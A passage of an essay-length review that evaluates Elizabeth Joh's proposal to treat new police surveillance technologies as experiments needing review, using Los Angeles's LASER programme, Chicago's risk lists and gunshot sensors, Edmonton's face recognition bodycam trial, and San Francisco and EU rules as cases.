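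A simpler problem was that some police areas ignored the formula. The database listed 112 people with no points, apparently because officers or detectives had put their names forward. Of the eight areas that the inspector general's staff visited, five accepted informal referrals and two did not use points. This supports Joh's view that the programme appeared objective but left plenty of room for discretion.

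Joh treats LASER as a test of the hypothesis that objective, data-driven predictions about high-risk people would reduce violent and gun-related crime. She also applies a different test when she introduces it as a programme that "failed to reduce bias". LASER's five listed objectives covered removing offenders, identifying gang members and gun offenders, restoring peace and cutting gun and gang crime, but not reducing bias.

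In its 2019 review, the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General could not determine whether LASER reduced crime. For about half of the actions in the database, it could not tell whether they were related to the programme. Officers who tried to check on or contact a listed person failed to find them about 70% of the time. Between 2017 and 2018, violent crime fell by 5% in the patrol zones and by 4% outside them. But about half of the police time recorded in the zones came from cars that were not in service, and in three areas, police had drawn a zone around a police building, so cars parked there counted as patrols.

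Joh rightly takes these problems as proof of a badly run experiment, but she omits earlier evidence on results. Uchida, Swatt and colleagues reported "sizeable reductions in gun-related crime in the target areas" in *The Los Angeles Smart Policing Initiative* (2012). She quotes that report's comparison of the programme to laser surgery but doesn't mention this claim. She also doesn't cite Uchida and Swatt's fuller evaluation, *Operation LASER and the Effectiveness of Hotspot Patrol* (2013), although the inspector general's review, which she cites throughout, refers to it.

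The evaluation compared gun crime in small reporting districts in Newton with gun crime in districts elsewhere in the city over the programme's first ten months. Where Newton used only the offender list, gun crime fell by a statistically insignificant 2%, according to the study's *Individuals* entry in the Evidence-Based Policing Matrix, an online catalogue of policing research. Gun crime fell significantly in districts that had both the list and the extra patrols, and the Matrix's *Neighborhood* entry rates the combination as effective.

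Craig Uchida helped to create the programme, so he was evaluating his own work. No district had the patrols without the list, so the study cannot separate the effect of the patrols from the effect of combining them with the list. Joh should still have discussed the study, which would have helped her argument because the part of LASER that she criticises had no detectable effect on its own. In April 2019, after the inspector general's audit, the city's police chief, Michel Moore, announced plans to scrap that part, according to Police Magazine (2019).

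### Who bore the burden, and how Joh chose the cases

Joh argues that the burdens of all three programmes fell mostly on communities that already had reason to distrust the police. In Chicago, residents of Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods had told federal investigators that officers ignored them when they reported crimes and at other times treated them so badly that they felt dehumanised.

Her best evidence is about the gunshot sensors. In 2021 the MacArthur Justice Center, a legal group, found that the city had put them in the twelve districts with the highest proportions of Black and Hispanic residents. It also found that the sensors produced tens of thousands of unfounded police deployments there, while unfounded responses to 911 calls were similar across the city. The group was not neutral, since it presented this analysis in a court brief supporting a defendant who was challenging ShotSpotter's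 reliability. But the inspector general's figures on how rarely alerts led to evidence are consistent with its analysis.

Joh accepts that these communities have the city's highest rates of violent crime. If the sensors had prevented shootings, residents would have benefited, and leaving them out might have been unfair. Her claim that the sensors were used unfairly therefore depends a good deal on her claim that they failed, and she did not use the best available evidence to show that they did.

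The racial make-up of the lists of people raises a different difficulty. In Chicago's pilot, 77% of the people listed were African-American. The later databases covered "disproportionately people of color", according to the ACLU of Illinois, while the inspector general noted that their racial make-up matched that of arrests in the city. Los Angeles had a similar pattern. Its active list was 53% Hispanic, 31% Black and 15% white, compared with 49%, 34% and 12% of arrests for serious violent crime.

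Joh does not use the Los Angeles figures and relies on the department's history, including the official inquiry that followed the beating of Rodney King in 1991. The figures suggest that the list did not make the racial pattern of arrests much worse, but they are weak evidence against her. Arrests depend partly on where police look and whom they stop, so matching them is a poor test of fairness. A list that reproduces the pattern of past arrests also directs more police attention to the same groups, and Joh objects to this accumulation of burdens.

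Joh says she picked three technologies that "later drew intense criticism", so they can show how a police experiment goes wrong but not how often that happens. All three come from large cities with inspectors general, and Joh notes that many places have no such office. Tools elsewhere may be doing worse without anyone noticing, or they may be working. Saunders and colleagues describe two field experiments with predictive policing that Joh does not discuss. In one, a study co-written by the software's developers, patrols guided by the software reduced crime more than patrols guided by human analysts. The other found no reduction in property crime compared with ordinary hotspot policing.

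## Review before, during and after a trial: Joh's proposals and how they would work

Joh writes that police technology experiments "are not inherently bad", and she ends her essay with a three-stage procedure for running them properly. The procedure takes up about a page, plus a chart.

Before a live trial, reviewers would ask whether testing the tool on a community is justified, given the possible harms and promised benefits. They would also look for another way to test it and carry out an ethical review, taking particular care with vulnerable communities. During the trial, the department would work from a testable hypothesis, follow a defined protocol, collect the data needed for evaluation, and accept oversight. A mandatory evaluation would then assess whether the findings support the hypothesis and whether side effects count against the tool even if the hypothesis is supported, and a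 trial that fails would have to end.

Stating the hypothesis in advance limits what a department can later count as success. Suppose a gunshot alert sends officers to a block where they find no gun but arrest someone for possessing drugs. Joh says the arrest does not show whether the sensors reduce gun violence, so the department cannot count it as a success. She mentions both lower crime and better clearance rates (the share of crimes that police solve) as benefits that might justify some harm. Under her proposal, Chicago's police would have had to say beforehand which of the two their risk list was meant to achieve.

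### What the procedure leaves open

Joh does not say who should review the trials. A department that reviews itself has a stake in the result. An IRB has experience protecting individual subjects but less experience judging how a tool affects a neighbourhood. An inspector general, where a city has one, knows the department well, but Joh notes that evaluating every experiment is not that office's job.

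Joh is also unclear about how much evidence an experiment needs to continue. She condemns experiments that continue after they "fail to deliver any proof of success", but in the next paragraph she says that no experiment "deemed a failure" should continue. The Los Angeles inspector general could not determine Operation LASER's effect on crime, so the programme should have stopped under the first rule but could have continued under the second. The first rule is better, because the second would let a department protect a programme by keeping bad records.

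But the first rule is hard for small departments to follow. If a town that averages ten shootings a year buys gunshot sensors and has eight the next year, nobody can tell whether the sensors helped, because chance alone often moves a count that small by three in either direction. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% fall at the usual 5% significance level, a simple before-and-after comparison needs about 350 shootings in the period before the sensors arrive and an equally long period afterwards. Few departments see that many shootings in a year. Small ones would have to pool their results or rely largely on a trial elsewhere.

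Joh does not say who would pay for these reviews. Police already buy many of the tools with federal grants, so some of that money could go to evaluation. A vendor that offers a free trial could also fund the evaluation, as long as someone else chooses the evaluator.

Joh says that failed experiments should not "be permitted" to continue, but she doesn't say who would have the power to stop them, which is the most serious gap in her proposals. Chicago extended its ShotSpotter contract in 2023 despite a critical audit, and nothing in her procedure would clearly have prevented the extension.

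### Edmonton's face recognition trial

A trial in Edmonton, Alberta, is a useful case for the procedure because both the police and the vendor presented it as a test. In December 2025 the city's police became the first in the world to try face recognition on body cameras made by Axon. According to Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025), up to 50 officers would wear the cameras until the end of the month, and the software would run whenever a camera was actively recording. The software compared faces with police mugshots.

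The watch list included 6,341 people whom police had flagged under headings such as "violent or assaultive" and "escape risk", plus 724 people with at least one serious criminal warrant, according to an Associated Press report in the Sentinel Colorado. The system checked the face of anyone within about 13 feet of the camera and reportedly deleted images that matched nobody on the list, according to The Record's *Canadian police department becomes first to trial body cameras*.

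Officers on patrol received no alerts. Trained colleagues checked possible matches later, an arrangement the police called "silent mode". This was a safeguard because a false match could not prompt the officer wearing the camera to stop someone. Silent mode also makes the trial a borderline case under Joh's definition, which requires intervention as well as surveillance. Still, police were scanning passers-by without their consent, and the trial's purpose was to decide whether to go further.

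The review before the trial was the weakest part. When a project collects highly sensitive personal information, Alberta requires the public body to produce a privacy impact assessment explaining how it will handle people's data. Diane McLeod, the province's information and privacy commissioner, received the police's assessment on the afternoon of 2 December, according to an Edmonton Journal report quoted in Pixel Envy's *Edmonton Police Preempt Privacy Commissioner in Facial Recognition Bodycam Deployment*. The police announced the trial that day and switched the cameras on the next day.

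The police argued that the regulations required them only to submit the assessment, not to wait for a response before running a proof of concept. McLeod disagreed, saying "There is no exception in the act for pilots", according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*. She warned that the trial might end before her review did. The trial probably did end first, because her review was still under way in mid-April, according to Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026).

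The Edmonton Police Commission, which oversees the force, had already reviewed the project in September 2025 and had no objections. Its chair, Ben Henderson, said the project was only proof-of-concept testing to collect data for further assessment, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*.

In medicine, calling something research triggers review, but in Edmonton a similar label was a reason for less of it. The police relied on the label to start before the commissioner had responded, and the commission relied on it when it raised no objection. Axon's chief executive, Smith (2025), wrote in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* that the trial was "not a launch" but "early-stage field research". Joh reports that Chicago's police, in their reply to the 2020 audit, also described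 their risk list as "experimental research", although it had been running for seven years.

Reviewers following Joh's procedure would have asked about other ways to test the cameras, such as having volunteers walk past them with their own photographs on a dummy watch list. Axon had also spent years on laboratory research. In 2019 the Axon AI Ethics Board, which advised the company, had concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras. Smith says the technology has since become much more accurate. Barry Friedman, a law professor and the board's former chair, told the Associated Press that Axon should disclose the evaluations behind that claim.

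The public could not check the software's record elsewhere either, because Axon declined to name the supplier. CBC News later obtained documents identifying it as the Israeli company Corsight AI. Police in Essex, England, had temporarily paused their use of a Corsight system after an initial assessment indicated possible demographic bias, according to Biometric Update. A reviewer would have wanted to know about that assessment, although it does not show that the Edmonton system was biased.

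An ethical review would also have had to consider who was on the list. Many entries came from flags officers had added after earlier encounters, so the list may repeat past patterns of policing, as Chicago's and Los Angeles's lists did. Temitope Oriola, a criminologist at the University of Alberta, told the Associated Press that the force's relationship with Indigenous and Black residents was sometimes "frosty". Axon acknowledged that distance, lighting and angle can reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin. Smith says the company's own ethics and equity council offered "insights", which is some scrutiny but not an independent review.

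The trial itself came closer to Joh's standard, with an end date, a limit on the number of officers and a procedure for checking matches. Its hypothesis was vaguer, as the police wanted to see whether the software "works as intended". Smith said that the benefits must outweigh the costs and risks, with "very low rates of harmful error", but neither he nor the police gave a number when announcing the trial.

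The exact error rate matters here because even a rate that might sound low in a press release can produce many false matches. Suppose the cameras capture 10,000 people, of whom 100 are on the watch list, and the software finds 90 of those 100. If it wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the other people, it produces about 10 false matches, and about one flag in ten is wrong. If it wrongly flags one in 100, it produces 99 false matches, and more than half of all flags are wrong.

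Axon tunes the system to avoid false matches, even if it sometimes misses people on the list. That is sensible when a false match could lead to an arrest. But the police also wanted to warn officers about dangerous people, and an officer who gets no warning may wrongly assume there is no danger. To measure misses, evaluators need to know which people on the list passed the cameras, which is another reason to use volunteers.

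The design also limited what anyone could learn. Silent mode could show whether matches were correct, but not whether alerts make officers safer or how officers treat the people they are warned about. The cameras ran only in daylight, so the results may not apply to night shifts. A fault then stopped the matching for a week, and the police asked for three more weeks in January. It is unclear whether they got the extra time.

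For the last stage, the police promised that the commission and a committee of the police chief would review the results before deciding on further testing in 2026. Henderson also expected a report before any further action. No results appear to have been published by late 2026, and *How Sheriffs Can Get Body Camera AI Right*, the R Street Institute's November 2026 account of the trial, gives none. Edmonton met several of Joh's conditions for running a trial but did not meet her conditions for starting one. It has also not met her requirement of an evaluation, at least in public.

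Kate Robertson, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, called the Edmonton police trial probably "the most high risk algorithmic surveillance program" she had seen in Canada, according to the lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026). That description seems too strong for a month of silent matching by 50 officers, though it may be fair for the live system the trial was meant to prepare for. Robertson also argues that the trial had no legal basis, which Henderson disputes.

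It is unclear who could have stopped the Edmonton trial. Alberta's government says that police services make their own decisions about "whether and how to test or use new technologies", according to Global News' *‘Need to do things differently’* (2026). McLeod told Global News that the province's new privacy law gives people no right to object to automated systems, decline them or appeal. Canada's privacy commissioners jointly call the law on police face recognition insufficient in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy guidance on facial recognition for police agencies*. Police in Western Australia also moved ahead of their regulator, starting a live face recognition trial from a marked van in June 2026 without consulting the state's privacy commissioner, according to McConvey (2026), in *Western Australia privacy commissioner not consulted on police facial recognition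 trial*.

### Two existing models

Some American cities already have a body that can refuse to let police acquire or use a surveillance tool. The local ordinances that Joh cites typically require formal approval beforehand, limit what contracts can contain, and provide some means of enforcement. San Francisco's 2019 ordinance, one of the strictest, banned face recognition by city departments and required each surveillance technology to have a policy approved by the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature. The board was supposed to approve a policy only if the benefits outweighed the costs and the policy protected civil liberties.

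That sounds like Joh's first stage, but the decision is political. Supervisors can find that benefits outweigh costs without any trial showing that the benefits exist. They can also reject a tool that works, and they should be able to if residents do not want it. Joh's procedure provides evidence, but she does not specify who makes the decision, so it would work well alongside a decision by supervisors.

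San Francisco has since weakened its rule. In March 2024 voters passed Proposition E, which lets police use a new surveillance technology for up to a year before they submit a policy for it to the board. They can then continue unless the board rejects the policy. That year could be a good trial if the police had to state a hypothesis and report the results, but Proposition E does not make approval depend on either. By the end of the year the department will have trained its officers and come to rely on the tool, which makes it harder for the board to reject the policy.

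The European Union's AI Act is closer to research ethics. Articles 60 and 61 cover real-world tests of high-risk AI systems before they go on the market. The company developing the system must get a national regulator to approve its test plan, although in some countries 30 days of silence counts as approval. A test can last six months and be extended by up to six more. The people involved must give informed consent and can withdraw at any time, and the regulator can suspend or end the test. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these articles apply from 2 August 2026.

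The European rule lets law enforcement tests go ahead without consent if asking for it would prevent the test, as long as neither the test nor its outcome has any negative effect on the subjects and their personal data is deleted afterwards. This partly addresses the consent problem that Joh's essay leaves aside. Silent mode would partly meet these conditions. But Edmonton's police planned to delete the still images and keep the original video, and they did not say in their announcement what reviewers would do if they recognised someone wanted for murder. Under the European rule, they could not use the trial to arrest that person.

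The exception suits tests of accuracy, but it could hardly cover a test of whether alerts reduce crime, because such a test may lead to stops and arrests, which are negative effects for the people concerned. Once a product is on the market, the rules also let a police force buy it without running a trial under Article 60. High-risk products must meet standards for accuracy and oversight, but nobody has to show that they make a city safer.

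### Would review change police practice?

Jessica Eaglin, a law professor who reviewed the essay for Jotwell in November 2025, admires Joh's question but doubts that a bioethical framework would lead police to act differently, particularly towards Black and Brown communities. She writes that science, like law, has long been used to subordinate people, and that research ethics rules often exist because scientists abused marginalised people. A police department could therefore adopt research procedures without treating residents any better.

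Joh could reply that the rules were a response to those abuses, so the history is a reason to want them. That is true, but Eaglin is asking what police would do with the rules. Edmonton gives her some support, because police there used the language of testing and started before the regulator had finished. A better reply is to have people outside the department review the trial, including residents of the area where it will happen, and to let them refuse it. The Common Rule already requires each IRB to include at least one member with no other tie to the institution. Joh asks reviewers to consider vulnerable communities but does not include members of those communities among the reviewers.

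Despite this doubt, Eaglin finds the essay valuable, both for the changes it could bring to police practice and because Joh asks what lawyers overlook when they treat these tools as technology rather than science.

A more practical worry is that review may discourage departments from testing openly. A police chief who announces a trial invites questions about consent, ethics and error rates, while one who just buys the tool may face none. In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (2019), Michelle Meyer and colleagues found a similar pattern in public attitudes, based on 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one scenario, a hospital director who wants doctors to follow safety precautions either prints them on badges, hangs them on posters, or randomly assigns patients to one approach or the other to see which works better. Participants often rated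 the comparison as less appropriate than imposing either approach on everyone.

The research covered nine subject areas but not policing, where people may object strongly to the tool itself. Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2020) also read this kind of evidence differently. In *Critical Condition*, they found that people did not dislike a company's experiment more than they disliked the worst option in it. If residents react the same way, a trial of a surveillance tool will be about as unpopular as the tool, and the police lose little by testing it.

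Joh's definition helps with the worry in principle, because an unproven rollout counts as an experiment whether or not the police call it one. For this to work in practice, a city should require review when police acquire or first use a tool, as the stricter surveillance ordinances do, rather than when they announce a trial. A department then couldn't avoid review by skipping the trial. The review could also be quicker for a small trial with a fixed end date than for a permanent purchase.

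Police can run controlled tests of this kind. One was a 2012 field experiment on predictive policing in Shreveport, Louisiana, which Saunders and two colleagues reported for RAND in *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014). The researchers grouped six police districts into pairs with similar levels of crime and chose one from each pair at random. For seven months, the chosen districts used software that forecast where property crime was likely in the coming month, on a grid of squares 400 feet wide. The other districts used conventional maps of past crime.

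The researchers found no statistically significant difference in property crime. Six districts were too few to detect a modest effect, and commanders did not follow the plan consistently, so the result does not prove forecasting useless. But the department knew what it had compared and had no evidence of success, which is enough to end a programme under Joh's stricter wording.

In 2024, a team at the University of South Carolina ran a randomised trial of software that drafts police reports, according to the R Street Institute. The software did not improve efficiency, because officers spent the time they saved checking the drafts. A follow-up study in May 2026 found that the AI-assisted reports scored lower on accuracy and on usefulness to investigators.
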